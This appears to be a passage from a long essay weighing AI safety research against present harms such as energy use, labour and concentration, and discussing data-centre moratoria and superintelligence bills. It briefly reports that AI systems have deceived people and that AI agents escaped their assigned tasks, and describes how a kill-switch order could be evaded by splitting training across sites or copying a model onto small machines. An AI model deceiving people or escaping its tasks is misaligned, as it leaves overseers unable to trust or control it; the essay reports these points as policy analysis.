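5. Safety researchers should therefore work on extinction and loss of control first.

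The calculation doesn't require longtermism. About 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. Yuelin Han and colleagues estimated in *The Unpaid Toll* (2024) that air pollution linked to American data centres could cause about 1,300 early deaths a year by 2030. Preventing all of those deaths for ten years would save 13,000 people. Safety research would do as much good if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1.6 in a million. If 80 billion future people also count, a reduction of one in 7 million would be enough. (The comparison leaves out damage from climate change and any deaths outside the United States.)

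Critics answer that nobody knows these probabilities. In a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction, but there are no past cases to check such estimates against. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of modern AI, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

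The argument also depends on how much research lowers the risk. Nobody could detect a change of 1.6 in a million, so neither advocates nor critics can show whether a particular research programme has passed the threshold.

*Big bang, low bar* defends taking the risk of an AI doomsday seriously, against a 2023 Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about it. It argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses extinction as hypothetical, but it's less help in deciding how many researchers should study extinction and how many should study harms that are already happening.

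Someone who cares only about extinction could still have good reason to study who controls today's AI systems. According to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), the social and political harms of existing AI could worsen other existential risks, even if nobody ever builds an AI system with goals of its own.

The more troubling objection is that the argument can excuse almost any present harm. If extinction counts for thousands of times more than everything else, no concern about wages or electricity bills can outweigh it. A company can then say it must build advanced AI before a less careful rival does. Doing so requires more scaling, which adds to the harm.

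Still, the severity of extinction risk can excuse only the harms that safety requires. OpenAI could have afforded to pay Sama's Kenyan workers far more, for example, and nobody has suggested that higher wages would have made extinction more likely.

### Gebru and Torres on the beliefs behind the argument

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the objection about excusing present costs in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements:

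- transhumanism, which favours enhancing people with technology;
- extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds;
- singularitarianism, the expectation that people will soon create superhuman intelligence;
- rationalism, a community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve how people reason;
- effective altruism and longtermism.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members and ideas, and that all descend from transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed. The movements promise a utopia if AI goes well and warn of extinction if it goes badly. Gebru and Torres think both beliefs drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), because people who warn of extinction often say the benefits are worth the risk.

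*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, lists the effects that the paper attributes to the race. Companies build systems for no defined purpose, so nobody can design proper tests for them. The systems use enormous resources, and the environmental damage falls mostly on marginalised groups. Treating AI systems as people helps companies avoid blame for harm to workers and users. Calling the project "safety" lets companies present themselves as protectors of humanity while "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability".

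The paper covers resource costs, workers, concentration and the motives behind safety work. No single statement from 2021 or 2023 covered all four. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, repeats the claim that the language of safety helps companies escape accountability.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article for Asterisk, a magazine with links to effective altruism, Brennan replies that Torres treats people who disagree with one another as followers of one ideology. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, whereas Marc Andreessen, a technology investor whom Gebru and Torres also place in the TESCREAL bundle, thinks delay would cause deaths. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to settle space.

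Brennan also objects that Torres mistakes thought experiments for plans. One example is Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit seems to justify a terrible act. Philosophers in these movements generally treat it as a paradox to solve. People who work on AI risk mostly think dangerous AI is fairly likely this century, so their case does not depend on tiny probabilities.

Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. The longtermist philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. A longtermist who accepts this has more reason than most people to cut emissions, and Brennan suggests they should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one because they think other risks are larger. Ord's estimate for AI over the next century is one in ten, a hundred times his figure for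 climate change.

Brennan is right that the paper's label covers too much. Seth Lazar, who shares many of the critics' concerns, has also called it highly polemical. And a movement's origins don't show that its predictions are false. But Gebru and Torres's point about testing doesn't depend on those origins. An engineer can test a bridge for a stated load, but there is no comparable statement of what a general-purpose model is for.

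Brennan also concedes that effective altruists, who talk about "getting off the crazy train" when an argument's conclusions become monstrous, have trouble naming a principled place to stop. The severity argument therefore depends on people's good sense to keep it from excusing terrible things, and Gebru and Torres have reason to doubt that every company building AI will show such good sense.

### Neglectedness

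Another reply is that an extra researcher usually does more good in a small field than in a large one. Many more researchers already study climate change and monopoly than AI safety, so a person choosing between them should choose safety.

Effective altruists often compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. In the version that 80,000 Hours popularised, the good done by an extra $1 million is the product of three numbers:

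- **Importance:** the good done by solving 1 per cent of the problem.
- **Tractability:** the percentage of the problem that people solve if they increase resources by 1 per cent.
- **Neglectedness:** the percentage by which $1 million increases the resources.

The Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, estimated global climate finance at $1.9 trillion in 2023. Most of that was investment in things like solar farms and electric cars, so donations are a fairer comparison with safety research. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that donors gave between $9.3 billion and $15.8 billion to limit climate change that year. The two American antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, together had about $659 million in fiscal 2024, although the Commission also handles consumer protection.

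The forum post that counted AI safety staff found 1,104 people. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost about $221 million a year.

| Field | Yearly spending | Increase from an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Climate donations (low estimate) | $9.3 billion | 0.011% |
| American antitrust agencies | $659 million | 0.15% |
| AI safety | $221 million (assumed salaries) | 0.45% |
| AI's own resource costs | $20 million (invented) | 5% |

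In percentage terms, an extra $1 million increases AI safety's resources about 42 times as much as it increases climate donations. For the same sum to do as much good when donated to climate, climate change would have to be 42 times as important or as tractable as AI safety.

The critics want someone to study the electricity, water and minerals that AI uses, so the relevant comparison is with spending on that research, not on the climate movement. There seems to be no published total for it. If 100 people worked on it full-time at the same assumed cost of $200,000 each, the total would be $20 million, and an extra $1 million would increase it by 5 per cent. That is 11 times the percentage increase that the same sum would bring to AI safety spending, so the argument from neglectedness would then favour the critics.

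The IEA projects that data centres will emit 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 1 per cent of the world's present energy emissions. AI's emissions are therefore about 100 times less important than climate change as a whole, but about 465 times more neglected on the invented spending figure. On that figure, an extra $1 million would do nearly five times as much good there as in climate work generally, if both were equally tractable. If actual spending on AI's emissions were $200 million, general climate work would do about twice as much good.

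A safety advocate can still argue that extinction is more than 11 times as important as AI's use of resources. That may be right, but it repeats the argument from severity. Neglectedness is a reason to put the field's present priorities ahead of climate change as a whole, but it gives little reason to put them ahead of AI's use of resources.

The case for leaving concentration to others is even weaker. The two antitrust agencies police every industry, from hospitals to groceries, on budgets that total less than a thousandth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend on capital in 2026. The Delphi panel ranked concentrated power among its gravest concerns, and 80,000 Hours says few people work on extreme versions of it. By the field's own framework, concentration is a good subject for more safety researchers to take up.

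The framework also doesn't recommend putting all the money into one cause. Brennan compares funding causes to picking apples, which is quicker if you take the low ones from many trees than if you strip one tree bare. Large effective altruist funders already divide their grants between work that helps present people and work that helps future people. By the same reasoning, they could fund a few studies of AI's water use without deciding that water matters as much as extinction.

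### Distraction

Critics often add that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harm. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, set out the argument like this:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, gives technology executives the main say in policy while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn debate towards the future, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
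2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. It therefore distracts from that harm.

People who reject the distraction argument doubt that warnings about extinction have drawn investment to AI, given technology executives more influence or kept policymakers from addressing present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they argue that ChatGPT's success explains this more simply than the warnings do. They add that technology executives already had plenty of influence. They also note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

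Some of this evidence is out of date, because Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risk the following year and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. None of these examples concerns electricity, water or data workers. Swoboda and colleagues also cite an analysis showing that searches for AI ethics and funding for ethics groups had held steady or grown. But interest in AI as a whole was rising fast, so the share going to ethics could still have been shrinking.

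The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants balanced by sex and political ideology. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions on one topic: existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep differences in style from affecting the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

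The table compares people who read about existential risk with those who saw no headlines.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
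| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, about three would still get a value below 0.05 by chance, so the values need correcting for the number of tests.

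People who read about extinction became more worried about it and, in most comparisons, slightly more worried about immediate harm too. Every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Only one result fits the critics' theory, a drop of 0.42 in how significant people thought immediate harm would be. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The title's "do not distract" is stronger than the text's conclusion that there was no consistent evidence of distraction.

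The experiments also measured the effect of reading five headlines once, whereas people have heard about AI and extinction for years. Among immediate harms, Hoes and Gilardi emphasise ethical problems, bias, misinformation and lost jobs, not electricity or water use.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from the experiments that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present ones.

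The difference matters because a person can worry about both extinction and bias, but a foundation can't spend the same $1 million on both, and a legislative committee with time for ten hearings can't hold twenty. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The second *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope and dropped its section on the environment, which suggests that institutions sometimes have to choose between issues.

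Safety research does not necessarily draw resources away from work on AI's other harms. If a donor who funds it would otherwise have bought malaria nets, the grant takes no money from efforts to help data workers. To settle whether such a trade-off exists, someone would have to check whether other work on AI shrank at foundations, universities and legislatures that took up existential risk, compared with similar ones that did not.

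Some safety advocates, such as Masley, agree that public attention is scarce. He fears that a politician who supports banning data centres will get credit for being tough on AI, and that voters will then see less need for a law on dangerous models. He says he is unsure how strong this effect is. This is the distraction argument in reverse, so if it is a reason for safety advocates to worry about protests against data centres, it is also a reason to take the critics' version seriously.

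### The division of work

No researcher can study every effect of AI, and specialists usually do better work than amateurs. If energy analysts study data centres and labour researchers study contracts, safety researchers can reasonably concentrate on models. By this argument, safety researchers aren't at fault for doing little work on those other subjects.

The division-of-work argument depends on somebody else studying the problem. It is strongest for electricity, because the IEA already tracks data centres' consumption and a safety researcher who repeated its calculations would add little. It is weaker for water, which researchers seldom study. It is weaker still for anything that only people inside AI companies can see, such as the hours of human rating behind a model, because outsiders can't study it.

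The division-of-work reply also depends on the field being clear about its limits. A group that says it studies loss of control has no duty to cover water use. But if a government relies on a safety institute for all its advice on AI risk, there may be no one to raise the subjects the institute leaves out. Bengio and colleagues were fairly open about the limits of their 2026 report.

Even a clearly defined field has to deal with the effects of its own methods. A chemist can leave river ecology to ecologists, but she still has to know what her laboratory pours down the drain. Similarly, safety researchers can't leave data workers' pay and health entirely to labour researchers, because RLHF and safety filters depend on those workers' labour.

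Roytburg and Miller use the term "scoping argument" for another reason engineers give for keeping the fields apart. Ethics researchers ask for things such as justice and inclusivity, which an engineer may not know how to build into a model. That may be a fair complaint about some ethics research, but it doesn't apply well to the costs of scaling, because kilowatt-hours and wages can be counted just as chip-hours can.

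Researchers in separate fields also need to learn about each other's results. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from their network, the share of collaborations within one field rose from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent. Researchers could still read papers from the other field, but most don't cite any.

### Common cause

Some safety advocates reply that they and the critics should be on the same side. They argue that scaling makes models more dangerous and uses more resources, so slowing it would reduce both the danger and the resource use. A safety researcher who wins a limit on scaling therefore helps the critics, even if she has never studied resource use.

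Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute comes close to this position in Keep the Future Human, an essay against building AGI. He says that some of the world's largest companies, and no longer researchers, are in charge of AI development, which is much of the critics' complaint about concentration. He proposes legal limits on computing power, including a cap of 10^27 operations on training a model. On the other side, Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres therefore wants much the same policy as Yudkowsky, whose ideas Torres considers dangerous.

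Safety advocates also have a practical reason to talk about more immediate harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. People's concern rises more when they hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health.

But slower scaling reduces both kinds of harm only if it limits the activities that cause each of them. At the speed per chip that Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, a training run of 10^27 operations would take about 810 million chip-hours. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, the run would use about 1.1 TWh, or 0.2 per cent of the electricity data centres used in 2025. Companies could obey a cap on training and still use far more electricity each year to serve customers.

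A local ban on data centres can protect a town's water and power, but Masley argues that it does little for safety. Companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and a developer that one county rejects usually finds another county. He cites Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours. Masley thinks a national moratorium combined with strict export controls might be good policy. To serve both safety and local resources, a limit would have to cover total computing over a large area.

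Masley also rejects an alliance built on claims he thinks are false, such as the idea that every prompt uses a bottle of water. He fears that people who learn to see AI as wasteful and useless won't believe that it could become dangerous.

Some critics reject the alliance for nearly the opposite reason. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that AI's promoters and people who warn of extinction both reinforce the idea that the technology is all-powerful. A critic who joins a campaign against superintelligence may therefore help spread the belief that attracts investors to AI. Gebru and Torres also object that companies use the language of safety to escape blame. A critic could still support a limit on computing to protect water supplies without mentioning extinction, because allies need to agree on the measure, not on every reason for it.

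Concentration is harder to fit into a common cause, because competition among more firms may make AI more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents an economic model in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, and safety makes AGI less likely to end in disaster. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster if it arrives. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they would be better off if nobody reached AGI.

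If the model is right, breaking up large AI companies could spread power more widely but also increase the risk of extinction. But the result assumes the industry's total resources stay the same. Smaller companies might be unable to afford the largest training runs, in which case a break-up could slow the race. Safety advocates and critics who agree on limiting data centres may therefore still disagree about whether to break up the companies that own them.

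## Limits on data centres as a shared demand

A data-centre moratorium is a legal halt to building new data centres, either for a set time or until lawmakers meet certain conditions. Environmental groups want one to protect water, the climate and electricity supplies. Some people who fear advanced AI also want limits on computing, because training a large model takes many chips and the power to run them. By the end of 2026 several environmental groups were making both arguments.

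### How a limit on electricity limits AI

A site's power supply determines how many chips it can run. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, a 100-megawatt site can run about 71,000 of them. At the per-chip speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, those chips would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations a day. With half the power, the site would use half as much electricity, and a company would have to train for twice as long or train a smaller model.

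Stopping new construction is a weaker measure, because existing sites keep running. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, could perform 10^27 operations in about 50 days. Anthony Aguirre would cap the training of any model at that amount. He argues in Keep the Future Human that a hard cap of this kind, with a limit on how fast a model may run, could probably prevent runaway superintelligence. A moratorium on new sites would leave enough computing power to reach his cap, though it could prevent much larger training runs later and slow the growth in the number of AI systems running at once.

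### How companies could get round a limit

A company that can't build in Ohio may build in Norway. This saves water in Ohio, but it helps the climate only if the Norwegian electricity is cleaner, and a dangerous model is equally dangerous wherever the company trains it. Some governments would welcome the business. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to CFG, a think tank, and RAND has advised the Commission to set up special zones where companies can build quickly.

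The moratorium bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 tries to close this route. It would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without similar protections, according to PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction*. That might persuade allies to pass similar laws, but Chinese companies could still buy chips from Huawei.

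If the law limits grid connections but not construction, companies could also avoid it by building private power plants. They could then burn gas on site, which might raise emissions without reducing computing. In March 2026 several technology companies promised President Trump that they would fund their own power infrastructure. Common Dreams' *Trump’s Big Tech Pledge Won’t Do* reports that the environmental group Food & Water Watch called the pledge "wholly inadequate" and said that such a steep rise in demand can push up household bills even if data centres stay off the grid. A halt to construction avoids this problem because it applies whatever the source of power.

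More efficient chips make a fixed limit on power less effective as a safety measure, though not as an environmental one. Suppose chips do 40 per cent more computation per unit of electricity each year. After five years, a 100-megawatt site would do 5.4 times as much computation (1.4^5) with the same power. To keep computation constant, officials would have to lower the limit by about 29 per cent a year, and better training methods could still make models more capable. The moratorium bill also covers upgrades to existing sites, according to TechRadar's *‘Congress is way behind where it should be’*. If that includes replacing old chips, the bill would slow these gains but keep less efficient chips in use.

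A limit on total computing also lets companies choose what to cut. OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers in 2025. If its supply stopped growing and customers' demand doubled, it would have to stop all research and training to meet that demand. It could instead raise prices, move free users to smaller models and keep training. Universities and hospitals that rent from cloud companies would also have to bid against AI laboratories with billions to spend. Everyday use could therefore shrink before frontier training does, the reverse of what most safety advocates want.

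A freeze on construction could also increase concentration, even if it reduced resource use. Five American companies already own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, and newcomers would have to rent from existing owners, who could charge more. Lawmakers could limit this effect by giving smaller users some right of access.

### Electricity as a way to monitor and stop AI

Safety policy on computing usually targets chips, because a few companies design most of them, whereas electricity can come from almost anywhere. Unlike chips, however, a site that draws hundreds of megawatts cannot be smuggled, because it needs land, transformers, cooling and usually a grid connection that officials must approve.

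Some governments already attach conditions to that approval. Ireland requires new data centres to provide new electricity generation. Singapore invites companies to compete for a limited amount of new capacity, and offers more to projects that use new kinds of green energy. Hydro-Québec, a public utility, has a separate category for cryptocurrency mining, and can charge customers differently if it finds them mining after they applied for another use.

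A safety version could require an applicant to say whether the site will train frontier models, who its main customers are, and how it would shut down in an emergency without cutting off a hospital that uses the same building. Independent auditors would check the answers before the utility connected the site. The same form could ask about water and fuel, so a single rule, without a moratorium, would give environmental groups and safety researchers information that companies now keep private.

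This information would also make an emergency order easier to carry out. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or terminate models that threaten catastrophic harm, according to *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026). Officials would need to know which buildings the model runs in. Controlling electricity works much less well against a model copied onto small machines. A company could also try to evade control by dividing a training run among several sites, describing it as ordinary cloud computing or switching to its own generators.

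### How the demand for a moratorium grew

The movement began with people who lived near proposed sites. Between May 2024 and March 2025, local opposition helped stop or delay projects worth $64 billion, according to an estimate in Common Dreams' *With First-of-Its-Kind Bill, Sanders and AOC Propose Moratorium*. In 2025 Food & Water Watch became the first national organisation in the United States to call for a complete halt to new AI data centres. That December more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium, and Sanders proposed one on Instagram.

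He and Ocasio-Cortez announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a further law. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) lists what that law would have to do:

- require the government to review AI products before release;
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and require union labour on data-centre construction;
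- let communities approve or reject data centres;
- prevent higher electricity bills for consumers and harm to the environment;
- require companies to report data;
- share the wealth that AI companies generate with the public.

The bill makes the safety of models a condition for building data centres. Section 3, quoted in Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'*, would require the government's review to ensure that products do not threaten "the future of humanity". Dossier, a hostile newsletter, warns that officials could use this vague standard to block software whose answers they disliked. The wording does give officials a lot of discretion. The halt would last until Congress had met every condition, so an agreement on electricity bills alone would not end it.

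In April Maine's legislature approved a moratorium on data centres larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a $550 million project in the town of Jay, and legislators failed to override the veto. In June more than 500 organisations, including Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth, asked Congress for a national moratorium, according to Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers*. That was more than twice as many as in December.

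New York went further than Maine. Governor Kathy Hochul announced a one-year moratorium on data centres after the legislature passed a bill, according to Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*. That October opinion article, from a partner organisation of Food & Water Watch, adds that Oregon's governor stopped issuing state permits and that Texas's Republican governor paused new ones for a time.

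### A second bill, and the November elections

In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The sponsors define superintelligence as an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, in a press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison and could force a company to dissolve.

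| | Data-centre bill | Superintelligence bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Advanced AI development for now, and superintelligence permanently |
| When the pause ends | When Congress passes a law on safety, work, bills and the environment | When a new federal department has rules and model reviews in place |
| Other countries | Bans AI hardware exports to those without similar protections | Seeks international agreements and uses export controls |

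The temporary pause in the second bill covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. At the speed per chip achieved in training Llama 3.1, Colossus 2 could perform that many operations in about half a day. The pause would therefore restrict training far more than a halt to construction would, but a company could still build data centres to run models it already had. The sponsors' list of what the bill would do includes nothing on water or electricity.

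In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to Landes, voters also passed about 33 of roughly 45 local measures on data centres, mainly because of concerns about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. He warns against treating these votes as support for a ban on superintelligence. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 79 per cent of voters put AI safety ahead of innovation, and majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans opposed new data centres in their communities. The same caution applies to these results, because someone can hold both views without wanting either bill.

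Neither bill had become law by the start of December. The sponsors will have to reintroduce them when the new Congress begins in January. President Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In September Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

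Democrats are also divided. Senator Mark Warner called the data-centre moratorium "idiocy", while Representative Frank Pallone supports one. Pallone is the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the obvious candidate to lead it in January. Food & Water Watch's *Representative Pallone* quotes him giving air, water and power bills as his reasons.

### Environmental groups that now oppose advanced AI

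Food & Water Watch's wider case against AI has grown. In a March report calling for a moratorium, Food & Water Watch (2026) listed lost jobs, social instability and corporate consolidation as AI's long-term effects on society. The letter it organised in June made almost the same points. By October its partner organisation wanted Democrats to support both a moratorium and a ban on superintelligence.

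*It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026), published on 13 November by two Food & Water Watch staff members, argues against advanced AI itself. It describes the technology's advance at companies such as Anthropic as a huge threat to the economy, democracy and the planet. Anthropic is the company most closely linked to AI safety, so any alliance between Food & Water Watch and the safety field is only partial.

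Smaller groups have made similar moves. David Kyler writes for the Center for a Sustainable Coast, a Georgia group that opposes data centres for environmental reasons. He welcomes several bills to control AI but doubts that their safeguards would work, because AI systems have proved able to deceive people. Safety researchers have made that argument for years.

The Limits to AI Act comes from CASSE, an organisation which holds that economies must stop growing to stay within the planet's limits. Stade (2026), in *Beyond a moratorium*, presents it as a way to limit AI's threats to humanity and nature. She begins with AI agents that escaped their assigned tasks and with the risk of extinction, then turns to energy, water, noise and air pollution. She writes that the largest data centre in 2010 could draw 0.1 gigawatts and that some now draw up to 2. In her view, political and business leaders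 are so intent on growth that they give little thought to human welfare.

Stade treats both harms as results of the pursuit of economic growth, which is a closer connection than a shared dislike of data centres. But many safety advocates would not go that far, because they want safe AI to make people richer and healthier. Someone who objects to growth itself could want to limit even perfectly safe AI.

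### What safety organisations say about data centres

Some safety advocates wanted to restrict data centres well before Food & Water Watch did. In a March 2023 article for Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called on governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips. He thought they should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international agreement. In 2025, researchers at his institute drafted a treaty that would limit training and track chips. Both proposals were meant to prevent human extinction, but a worldwide shutdown of large clusters would also save more electricity than any moratorium now before a legislature.

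The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. Signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The statement warns of extinction and of people losing work, freedom and control. It does not mention electricity or water, although the Institute had listed environmental degradation among AI's harms in 2023.

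PauseAI campaigns for an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems. ControlAI, a British group, has persuaded more than 100 members of the British Parliament to support binding rules on such systems. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that bills to ban superintelligence have since appeared in the United States and Britain. Local moratoria on data centres do little to advance these demands, but this difference in method doesn't mean that the groups oppose such moratoria or think energy is unimportant.

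Dario Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. On 30 November he instead proposed required risk assessments before training, independent tests, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. That is at least 100 times the delay that Arvind Narayanan expected from a one-year ban on data centres in one state, though it applies to only one company's model.

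### Whether an alliance would be honest

Campaigners' statements give some support to Andy Masley's worry about an alliance built on false claims. In March Meghan Pazik of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said data centres raise household energy bills by "upwards of 250%", which would turn a monthly bill of $150 into $525. The IEA found no consistent connection between data centre growth and electricity prices.

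A safety advocate would be dishonest to repeat such a claim if she didn't believe it. She could honestly support the same moratorium if she gave her own reasons, just as a doctor can support a tobacco tax for people's health and an accountant can support it for the budget. She would also have to consider whether her support helped spread the false claim. A joint campaign could avoid much of this difficulty by asking companies to disclose their electricity and water use, which would give everyone better figures.

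### Objections to a moratorium

Turner Lee and West, writing for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, want to hold AI companies accountable. Their title, *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, is a fair objection to a moratorium on its own, because a company could still release dangerous models from its existing sites. It is a weaker objection to the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, which would keep the halt until Congress passed rules for AI products. The bill's strategy works only if companies want new sites more than they dislike the rules.

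Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders think the larger problem is that data centres distract people from corporate wealth and power. They suspect that AI companies would rather argue about buildings than about how their products affect schools or medicine. Companies can lose many proposals and still build enough data centres. In Saline township, Michigan, officials voted to reject a site backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the township of 3,000 people and won a settlement that let them build.

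The Saline case also weakens Reason's objection that a national moratorium is unnecessary because towns can already refuse data centres. A federal halt would protect a town that could not afford a lawsuit. But Reason is right that it would also block data centres in communities that wanted them. Loudoun County, Virginia, used tax revenue from its data centres to reduce residents' car tax.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders also think that people concerned about the climate should focus on something other than data centres. Heating buildings causes 10 per cent of the world's carbon emissions, they write, and heat pumps running on renewable power could cut that by four-fifths. That would save 8 per cent of world emissions, whereas the IEA projects that data centres will produce roughly 1 per cent of energy emissions in 2035. This is a good reason to put heat pumps first, but a government can promote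 heat pumps and limit data centres at the same time.

Critics on the right say that a moratorium would help China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested calling the bill the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act". The danger depends on how long the moratorium lasts. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. If the five largest American owners added no more and China's stock doubled every year, China would overtake them in about four years. A one-year moratorium would reduce the American lead only slightly, but one that lasted until Congress met every condition might reduce it much more.

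From the left, Truthdig's *Is the AI Industry Reformable?* criticises the bill for leaving AI in corporate hands. Workers would get union jobs and a share of the gains, but the same executives would decide what to build. Bernie Sanders has separately proposed that the government own half of AI companies. Perticone, in *Bernie Sanders Has His Eye on AI*, points out that a moratorium would reduce the value of the government's stake. Owning that stake would also give the government the conflict of interest that critics see in safety researchers who own shares, because the public's wealth would depend partly on scaling.

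Some people who want strong regulation oppose the superintelligence bill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objects in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a permanent ban by one country goes too far. He supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary.

### What joint campaigns say about neglect

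The Existential Risk Observatory's signature in 2025 is evidence against the charge that AI safety researchers have been silent about these costs. Most of the 2026 alliances don't provide similar evidence, because they consist of environmental groups that adopted a safety demand. For example, Food & Water Watch's fear of advanced AI doesn't show whether safety researchers study AI's water use.

Campaigning is also not research, since a person can sign a letter without knowing how much computation a megawatt allows. To answer the charge that they have done little work on the subject, safety researchers would have to study questions that a moratorium raises, such as whether laboratories short of power would cut training or everyday use first, and how reliably electricity records would reveal a large training run. Those studies would bear directly on loss of control, so a researcher could do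 them while still believing that extinction risk takes priority.
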